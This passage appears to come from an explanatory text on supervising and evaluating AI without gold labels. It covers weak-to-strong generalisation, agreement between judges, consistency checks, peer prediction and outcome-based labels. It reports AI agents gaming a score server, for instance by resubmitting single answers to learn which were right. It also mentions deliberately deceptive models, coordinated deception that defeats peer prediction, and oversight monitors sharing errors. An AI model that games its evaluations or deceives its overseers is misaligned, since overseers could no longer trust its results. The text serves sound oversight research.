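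A small model can play the weaker overseer more cheaply than people can. Burns, the first author of the paper on contrast-consistent search, tried this with a different team at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study first released in 2023, used models from the GPT-4 family and followed these steps:

1. Train a small model on gold labels. This is the weak supervisor.
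2. Have it label new questions, mistakes included.
3. Train a large model, the student, on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the large model on gold labels, as a ceiling.
5. Score all three against gold labels on a test set.

The student could simply learn to copy the supervisor. The researchers hoped for something better, because a large pretrained model may already be able to do the task and need the weak labels only to see which task is meant. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

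PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

PGR is the share of the gap closed, as on the earlier benchmarks, but measured from the supervisor's score instead of the score on direct questions. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling model.

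Every number in this formula requires gold labels, and so does training the ceiling model. A larger training set can raise the ceiling, as it did for Shrivastava and colleagues, and a higher ceiling lowers the same student's score. If the ceiling in the example rose from 80% to 90%, the student's PGR would fall to 0.5. A high PGR also doesn't mean the student is reliable, since at 75% accuracy it still gets a quarter of the questions wrong.

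Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often closed more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, they closed almost none of it with the weakest supervisors and more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, students usually closed about 10%. The researchers concluded that training on human ratings may work poorly for superhuman models unless better methods are found.

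One improvement was to reward the student for keeping its own confident answers when they contradicted the supervisor's. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method counts an answer as "true" if the student scores it in the top half, which makes sense because the researchers had roughly balanced the data. If only 3% of functions were flawed, the cut-off would have to change, and the researchers suggest estimating the right proportion from the supervisor's labels. A supervisor that misses most flaws would make that estimate too low.

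The student often improved early in training and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Using gold labels to choose when to stop training would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on the language benchmarks. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues call this cheating and report it only to show how much performance the student lost by imitating the supervisor's mistakes. They used gold labels to compare methods during development, but held out GPT-4 and about half the language tasks.

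### Which mistakes the student copies

How well a student does depends on what kind of mistakes its supervisor makes, as well as how many. The researchers showed this by making several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. When the errors were random, there was no pattern for the student to learn, and it often kept improving throughout training. When the errors all fell on the longest questions, the student quickly learned to repeat them. Reviewers probably make patterned mistakes about code too, such as always missing one kind of flaw.

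In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to each question, in wording such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then fit its training labels perfectly by repeating that answer.

| Training method | Usual PGR (approximate) | PGR with the supervisor's opinion in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on weak labels | 0.2 | 0.002 |
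| With the reward for confidence | 0.8 | 0.046 |

The student had become the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues described, except that it simulated a small model.

The main weakness of using small models as stand-ins for human supervisors is that a large model may find their errors harder to predict than human ones. Large language models learn from human writing, so they may be very good at predicting what people will say, including their misconceptions, but they have had no such training in predicting a small model's mistakes. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that their results may therefore be too optimistic about human supervisors.

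They also worry that the student may have seen the answers. Simple science questions like those in one of their benchmarks probably appear in GPT-4's training text, whereas nobody has written down what only a superhuman model knows. To rule this out, they ran a test on images. AlexNet, an older image classifier, supervised a model that had learned from unlabelled images alone. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, which gives a PGR of 0.42. Weak supervision can therefore bring out an ability that the student never saw described. The images still showed things that people can recognise, so the test doesn't cover concepts that people lack.

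The argument for the analogy is that nobody can yet experiment on broadly superhuman models, and waiting until someone can may be dangerous. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues recommend building closer analogies, listing the differences that remain, and measuring how much each one matters. The test with the supervisor's opinion measured how much imitation matters. It can't show how easily a future model would imitate people, but it shows that ease of imitation could make the difference between a PGR of 0.8 and one near zero.

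As with model organisms, a failure is more informative than a success, because a model can probably imitate people's mistakes more easily than it can imitate a small model's. The researchers suggest making success more informative by having people label questions outside their expertise. The labels would then contain human mistakes, and experts could still score the student.

### From easy questions to hard ones

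In easy-to-hard training, the overseer makes no mistakes but can answer only easy questions. Researchers train a model on gold labels for easy questions and score it against gold labels for hard ones. The inference is the same as before, except that the gap is in the difficulty of the questions rather than the overseer's accuracy. For code, researchers could train a model on flaws that any reviewer would spot and test it on flaws that only specialists find. They would then have to assume that the trend continues to flaws that nobody finds.

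At about the same time as Hase and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested the idea on chess puzzles, which are rated for difficulty by how people fare against them. They trained models only on easy puzzles, with the maximum rating set between 800 and 1,300. The models did well on average, and often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did about as well as models with no puzzle training, or slightly worse. Someone with labels only up to 1,500 would have seen mostly improvement, with no sign that it disappeared on much harder puzzles.

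Results on language tasks depended on how the researchers defined difficulty. When GPT-4 rated the questions, models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% did very well on the hard ones. But GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although some were easier for small models because they gave more context. If the ratings were often wrong, the "easy" set contained hard questions, which would make the method look better than it was. The researchers also defined difficulty by the smallest model that consistently got a question right. With that definition, adding harder training questions generally raised accuracy, although large models often did well with easy questions alone.

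These data had no distracting features or severe imbalance. On Canavan and colleagues' more awkward datasets, easy-to-hard training beat the label-free methods in some tests but was not reliable.

### AI agents that optimised the score

PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate, so AI agents can search for methods that increase it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 do this search. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The student's task was to judge which of two chat replies was better.

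The researchers removed all labels from the agents' workspaces. An agent could devise a method, run it, and send the student's answers to a separate server, which returned the PGR. Agents could do this any number of times, and they shared their findings with each other.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000.

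One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used contrast-consistent search and chose whichever direction of the probe agreed more often with the weak supervisor. This identifies which direction means "true" without gold labels, provided the supervisor is right more than half the time on the questions at hand. Reviewers who missed nearly every subtle flaw might not be right that often about subtle flaws.

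The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- An agent could change one answer, resubmit, and see from the change in PGR whether the new answer was right. Agents did this for the five test questions they were least sure of.
- Some trained many models that differed only in their random starting points, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next set.
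- On maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and ignored the supervisor.
- On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions prevented them only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries. The team could do this because people understood what the agents had done.

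### Whether the gains carried over

Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring effectively turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Choosing the method with the highest score favours lucky ones. Suppose 100 methods all have a true accuracy of 75%, and researchers score each on 1,000 questions. If the scores vary independently, the highest will be about 78.4%. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 80%, that method's measured PGR will be 0.92, although its true PGR is 0.75. Luck of this size can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it is a reason to test the winning method on new data.

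The researchers did this with two of the agents' methods. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves.

| | PGR on maths | PGR on code |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Other method | 0.75 | Worse than the weak supervisor |

Even 0.47 was about twice the best human-tuned method's result on code. The other method relied on the student's answers to direct questions, which were much weaker on code than on maths. A user without labels would need to know in advance which situation applied.

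The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system. The method improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but its PGR in the original experiment was 0.78, well below the highest. One attempt with one method is weak evidence either way, and the researchers suspect that they elicited the larger model's preferences poorly.

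Scoring a method on questions of a different kind did not always reveal whether it relied on shortcuts. On maths and code, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the separate, harder test questions, presumably because the same patterns were present there. Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend letting agents work with several datasets and then testing the agents' ideas on new ones.

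The finished methods train a student without gold labels, so they count as label-free in the usual sense, but the search that produced them used gold labels to compute every score the server returned. Nobody could run the same search on a superhuman task, because without gold labels the server could not compute PGR. Only a finished method could be applied to such a task, and the reason to trust it there would be its record of transfer between labelled tasks. So far, one method has worked on two new datasets, another has worked on one of them, and a trial on a larger model showed no clear gain.

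Chen, Wen and Kirchner later extended the approach from PGR to safety benchmarks. Their *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports that agents found training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, while largely preserving general ability. The full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), acknowledges that the benchmarks are only proxies for misbehaviour in use and that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

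### When nobody can score the task that matters

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute think this limitation could cause plans to have AI agents take over safety research to fail. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) focus on tasks with no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a new model's safety. People can't train agents directly on such tasks, because their feedback would reward convincing mistakes.

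Researchers could train agents on an easier task and hope that the ability transfers. Bowkis and colleagues call the easier task the "training proxy" and the one that matters the "true task". In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent might learn a great deal about model behaviour from the proxy, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, it could predict every result and still be unable to design a test that does.

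Researchers would measure the transfer by comparing performance on the proxy task and the true task. They can score only the proxy, because scoring the true task requires judgment they lack. If they had that judgment, they could train on the true task directly and might not need a proxy.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. One is to understand generalisation well enough to predict when a proxy will work. The other is to make the true task easier to judge, for instance by splitting it into parts that people can check. Some parts would still be hard to judge, and mistakes in different parts may be related, which makes the parts hard to recombine.

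Anthropic hopes that if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train agents to judge less clear-cut research. But people would first have to determine whether the method worked on those judgments too, and PGR on chat, maths and code can't show that.

When researchers can't measure transfer directly, they can still gather evidence by choosing pairs of tasks in which the task treated as the true one has known answers. They hide those answers during training, then use them to see which proxies work. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments of this kind, with two sources of known answers.

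One source is tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. This is sandwiching again, and it has the same limit, since it only provides answers that experts already have. It may also miss the errors that matter most, because AI agents may make mistakes that no person would. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. An expert can recognize this clue once someone points it out, but might not think to look for subtler ones.

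The other source is research that people finished after a model's training data ended. The answers are now known, but the model can't have read them, and even experts didn't know them when the training data ended. For example, every reviewer of FFmpeg missed one flaw for 16 years, and that flaw could be a test case for a model whose training data end before its discovery. A method that labelled the function "flawed" would have been right where every reviewer was wrong, which sandwiching can't show.

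Such cases are scarce because few important results have appeared since the newest models' training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older, weaker models, for which more research counts as new. This makes more cases available, but the models tested are less like the ones people are worried about. The finished problems are also a biased sample, since they include only those that somebody solved and confirmed and leave out any flaw that nobody ever finds.

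## Agreement between judges and consistency of answers

If nobody ever finds a flaw in a function, that flaw will never have a gold label. Several human reviewers, detectors or language models can still judge the function, and researchers can count how often these judges agree. If the judges make mistakes independently, these counts are enough to work out how accurate each one is.

Medical researchers sometimes have to compare diagnostic tests without knowing for certain who is ill. In 1980, Hui and Walter published a method that gives the same two tests to two populations with different rates of the disease. Each population provides three independent frequencies, and the total of six is just enough to solve for six unknowns: how often each test misses the disease, how often each gives a false alarm, and how common the disease is in each population. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled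 Data* (2024) applies the method to classifiers.

Crowdsourcing projects, which pay many people to label data, often use a procedure that Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979. It starts from a guess at the labels, usually the majority vote, and estimates each person's error rates from that guess. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to the more reliable people, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) warn in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that the procedure can settle on a poor solution if the first guess is bad.

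### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose three judges say whether each of many functions contains a flaw. Both their answers and the truth are coded as +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". A judge's answer times the truth is +1 when the judge is right and −1 when wrong. For a judge with accuracy a, this product averages a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1.

Now multiply two judges' answers together. The truth times itself is always 1, so this gives the same result as multiplying their right-or-wrong scores. If each judge is equally likely to be wrong about flawed and clean functions, and the judges' mistakes are independent given the truth, the average product for judges i and j is

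(2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

This average is also the share of functions on which the two judges agree minus the share on which they disagree, so anyone can calculate it without gold labels. Judges A, B and C with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would produce these figures:

| Pair | Functions on which they agree | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

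Someone who sees only this table can calculate A's accuracy. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which is the square of 2a − 1. The square root is 0.8, so A's accuracy is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C.

Parisi and colleagues drop the requirement that judges be equally good at both classes. They use the covariance of two judges' answers, which is

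(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − b²)

Here π is a judge's balanced accuracy, and b is the share of flawed functions minus the share of clean ones. Without knowing b, one can rank the judges but not estimate their accuracy. Imbalance also shrinks the covariances. If 3% of functions are flawed, b is −0.94 and the last factor is about 0.12, so it takes far more data to distinguish the covariances from noise. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger also used the way three judges' answers vary together in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014). They proved that, if errors are independent, the estimated accuracies approach the true ones as the data grow.

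The approach can work on real data. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, combined agreement with logical constraints, such as the rule that nothing can belong to two mutually exclusive classes. On four datasets, the estimates they made without gold labels came within a few percent of the true accuracy, which they needed gold labels to measure.

### Other explanations for the same agreement

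The three agreement rates above fit at least two other situations equally well.

| Judge | Accuracy if judges track the truth | If every answer is reversed | If judges track a belief that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 56% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 54% |

Reversing every answer replaces each a with 1 − a, which changes the sign of both factors in the formula and leaves their product the same. Parisi and colleagues choose between these two possibilities by assuming that most judges do better than chance. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary questions but not for ones on which a misconception is common.

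In the last column, the judges follow popular belief but depart from it independently, A on 10% of questions, B on 20% and C on 30%. The formula then measures how often each judge follows the belief. If the belief is right 60% of the time, and the judges' departures have nothing to do with whether it is right, A's true accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%. Collecting more questions doesn't help, because it only makes the estimates of the same three agreement rates more precise. As with the theorems about probes and concepts, choosing between the answers requires an assumption.

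Adding judges can expose some violations of the assumption that judges make independent mistakes. Four judges form six pairs but have only four accuracies, so there may be no set of accuracies that would produce all six agreement rates. Suppose a fourth judge, D, is right 70% of the time, like C. If their mistakes are independent, C and D should agree on 58% of functions. If they agree on 75%, something other than the truth must be influencing both.

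Parisi and colleagues analyse a case like this, in which a "cartel" of judges aims at some target other than the truth. The cartel adds a second pattern to the covariances, and a vote weighted by the main pattern can withstand a small cartel. But the formulas are the same for both groups, so they can't identify which judges are honest and which are the cartel. If every judge follows the same popular belief, the covariances contain only one pattern and give no sign of a problem.

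Allowing for dependent errors in the equations doesn't solve the problem. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out that the correlation between two judges' errors is a separate unknown from their error rates. With three judges, three accuracies and three correlations must be determined from only three agreement rates.

When two judges give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. A and B disagree on 26% of functions, so their error rates must add up to at least 26%. This requires no assumption about their errors. High agreement doesn't show that error rates are low, because two judges can agree about every function and be wrong about all of them.

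### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may be less independent than they seem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same answer on the questions both got wrong.

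| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more alike, but a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection also gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers adjusted for company and architecture.

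Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who have never met might both choose the same one. Such shared mistakes violate the formula's assumption that errors are independent, so it fails whether the models copied a mistake from shared training text or each made it separately.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy:

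similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions were only slightly more likely to produce similar answers, so difficulty doesn't explain most of the trend.

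A few shared mistakes can badly distort an estimate. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of functions. On one function in ten, the same misleading comment fools all three. On the others, each is right eight times in nine, independently of the other two. Each pair then agrees on about 82% of functions, and the formula estimates each judge's accuracy at 90% instead of the true 80%.

Shared mistakes also limit the accuracy of majority voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Identifying the best model requires gold labels. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same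 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong, and on some of these they unanimously chose the same wrong answer, which a user relying on agreement would have trusted most.

The problem also arises when one model marks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored against gold labels, the smaller Qwen model got 41% and the Llama model 51%. Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted mistakes they would have made too, and underrated more accurate models, sometimes marking correct answers as wrong.

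All these studies needed gold labels to show which answers were wrong. Without labels, researchers could still choose judges that work differently or use separate sources of information. Parisi and colleagues suggest that this makes the judges' errors more nearly independent. But different methods don't guarantee independent errors. The anomaly detectors in earlier experiments used two different scoring rules, and their performance still correlated at 0.97.

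### Contradictions that prove an error

Researchers can also compare a single judge's answers with one another. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed testing models on related questions whose true answers must satisfy some rule, even if nobody knows those answers. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

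Consistently renaming a function's variables doesn't change whether the function has a flaw. A detector that calls one version flawed and the other clean must be wrong about one of them. If this happens with 20% of such pairs, at least 10% of the detector's answers are wrong. The true error rate could be much higher, because consistent answers can also be wrong, as when a detector calls every function clean.

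Fluri and colleagues applied the idea to chess, where the best programs are already superhuman. They used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its ratings should stay the same, or nearly so, after each of the following changes:

| Change | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
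| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but could be serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate. A beginner who couldn't judge either estimate could still see that they conflict.

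Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Deliberately looking for positions that caused contradictions found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did. The number of contradictions found therefore depends on how hard the testers look, as well as on the program.

For the forecasting tests, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 about events whose outcomes weren't yet known. The table shows the share of tests with a strong contradiction. For the last column, the prompts told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

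| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Running totals and records move only one way | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The special prompt nearly eliminated contradictions of the kind it targeted, but the other two rates didn't improve. This matters because developers can test only a limited number of rules, and a model that learns to satisfy those rules may be no more consistent elsewhere.

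In one legal test, GPT-3.5 Turbo used real criminal records to decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. The researchers then made each record better or worse and tested the model again. In 78 cases, it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. In another test, a model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When the researchers reworded the fact to which this model gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions changed, but only 7% of its "violation" predictions did.

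These tests use no gold labels, but people still choose the rules and decide whether two questions are equivalent. Fluri and colleagues checked the computer-written rewordings by hand but acknowledge that some might still have changed a question's meaning. They also caution that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs".

### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether consistency predicts accuracy in eight language models, with and without written reasoning. They used two sets of questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended, so they could score the forecasts against the outcomes.

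The researchers measured inconsistency partly by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning an election that only one can win. A trader could sell the forecaster a 60-cent ticket on each candidate that pays a dollar if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar, making at least 20 cents. Their measure uses a more elaborate market but follows the same principle.

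They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25. The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with the Brier score, with ranges covering both sets of questions and two measures of inconsistency.

| Check | Correlation with forecast error |
|---|---|
| All ten checks combined | 0.49 to 0.85 |
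| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.69 to 0.92 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | −0.36 to 0.67 |

The more consistent forecasters were therefore usually more accurate, probably partly because more capable models are better at both consistency and accuracy. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with their forecast error, but less strongly than consistency did (0.38 and 0.55). The researchers tested few forecasters and acknowledge that the trend may not hold for future ones. They also needed the outcomes to learn that the conditional-probability check was informative and that the check on opposites could be misleading.

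Paleka and colleagues tried to exploit the correlation by building a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they are consistent. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules it enforced, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the consistency checks, even though its answers contain no information about the world.

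Methods that use consistency as a training objective, such as contrast-consistent search and internal coherence maximization, run the same risk. Some developers also train reasoning models by rewarding the answer they give most often, which would reward a model for a mistake it makes consistently. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

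### Rewarding answers that help to predict other answers

Consistency checks give a judge no reason to say anything informative, since bland answers can pass. Peer prediction, a technique from economics, tries to provide that reason by scoring each participant's answer on how well it helps to predict what others say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of participant B's answer before and after seeing participant A's. A's score is

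log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

If A's answer raises the probability the expert assigns to B's answer from 0.2 to 0.6, A scores log 3, or about 1.1. If the probability falls to 0.1, A scores about −0.7. The expert doesn't need the right answer, and it can be a much smaller model than the participants.

A theorem about the method assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they have the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Under this assumption, honest answering is an equilibrium, in which nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to change strategy, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. The researchers call the shared prior unrealistic and prove an approximate version of the theorem for large, varied groups whose beliefs differ within limits.

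"Honest" in this theorem means that participants report the answer they privately reached, whether or not it is true. Participants who sincerely hold the same misconception will predict one another's answers well and earn high scores. Reversed answers are again a problem, because if everyone swaps "yes" and "no" and the experts expect this, each answer carries as much information about the others as before.

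To test the method, Qiu and colleagues used the gold labels for 37,079 questions in 85 fields only to measure accuracy. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

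The scores followed accuracy much better in some fields than in others. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.75 in physics and 0.02 in the humanities. It was −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. The researchers suspect that the method works better in science and mathematics because participants' prior beliefs differ less there.

The choice of expert also matters. In a test on individual answers, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by trying several on a small set of tasks with gold labels.

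They also varied how many of the four participants were instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one participant was deceiving, but higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceiving, and results were mixed with three. The theorem covers a participant who starts deceiving alone, and the researchers leave coordinated deception as an open problem. Coordinated deception could arise easily if the participants are copies of one model with the same hidden aim.

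Disagreement and contradiction can show that a detector is unreliable even when nobody knows the right answers. Showing that it is reliable requires an assumption about how errors arise, for example that the judges seldom make the same mistake for the same reason. A developer could make that assumption more plausible by pairing a detector that analyzes code with one that monitors the program as it runs, and could test the assumption on functions with known flaws. Both detectors might still miss a flaw that looks harmless in the code and appears only under conditions that nobody thought to test.

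## Later outcomes, machine-checked proofs and follow-up of flagged cases

Later outcomes can serve as gold labels without anyone judging the answer when the method gives it. For example, someone may eventually run a program under conditions that reveal a flaw. Machine-checked proofs can also serve as gold labels, as can independent evidence that investigators find when they follow up a flagged case.

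### Waiting for the outcome

When a model forecasts how likely an event is, the label is whether the event later happens. Since this label isn't anyone's opinion, it can show that a model outperforms people. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) suggests that language models may one day think of possibilities that human forecasters miss. The outcome could confirm such a forecast even though a panel of experts might reject it.

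In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained the openly available model Qwen3-32B on outcomes of this kind. They hid any information from after the forecast date, then rewarded the model using a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score for stating the true probability. The Brier score, where lower is better, is one such rule. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.30 for 100%.

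The training improved the model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The model also outperformed another Qwen model with seven times as many parameters.

The model learned from the outcomes of events, which are labels even though nobody annotated the events. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster to remove contradictions, and it is closer to a label-free method because they used outcomes only to score it. Without those outcomes, the drop in contradictions would have looked like a gain in accuracy.

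The wait for an outcome can be long. The flaw in FFmpeg went unnoticed for 16 years, so a researcher who scored a detector after ten years would have recorded the function as clean and counted a correct flag as a false alarm. For some questions, no amount of waiting can prove that there is no flaw. Even when the answer does arrive, it may describe a model that developers have already replaced.

Experiments can shorten the wait for an outcome, but someone has to know which experiment would answer the question. The AlphaZero teaching study, for example, used new puzzles to test concepts that nobody could name.

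The outcomes available for scoring are also a biased sample. Forecasters are easiest to score on events that resolve soon and unambiguously, such as elections, and a good record there may not carry over to vaguer or more distant questions. Acting on a warning can also prevent the outcome that would have tested it. If a developer holds back a model because a detector flagged it, nobody finds out what the model would have done. The developer could learn more by ignoring some warnings at random, but this would be reckless if the possible harm were serious.

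### A proof that few people can follow

Mathematics has a quicker source of labels. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, someone writes a claim and its proof in formal terms, and the computer accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. This works just as well for proofs that few people could follow.

OpenAI announced such a proof in September 2026. An unreleased model had found that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the proof, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but had great difficulty learning anything from it.

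In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from the model, grouped into 372 families of related results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI describes Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promises more. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

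The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that also affected the other two, and revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the errors: Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the error rate is unknown because nobody had carefully checked all the others. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

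For the rest, people have to read the argument. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that without expert review it is hard to establish whether a research-level proof is correct. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the October results to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

The checked results can't be used to estimate how many of the others are wrong. A false result can't have a valid Lean proof, so if 10% of all the results are false and 42% have been formalised, all the errors are in the remaining 58%, and about 17% of those are wrong. The unchecked results resemble the checked ones less as more effort goes into formalising.

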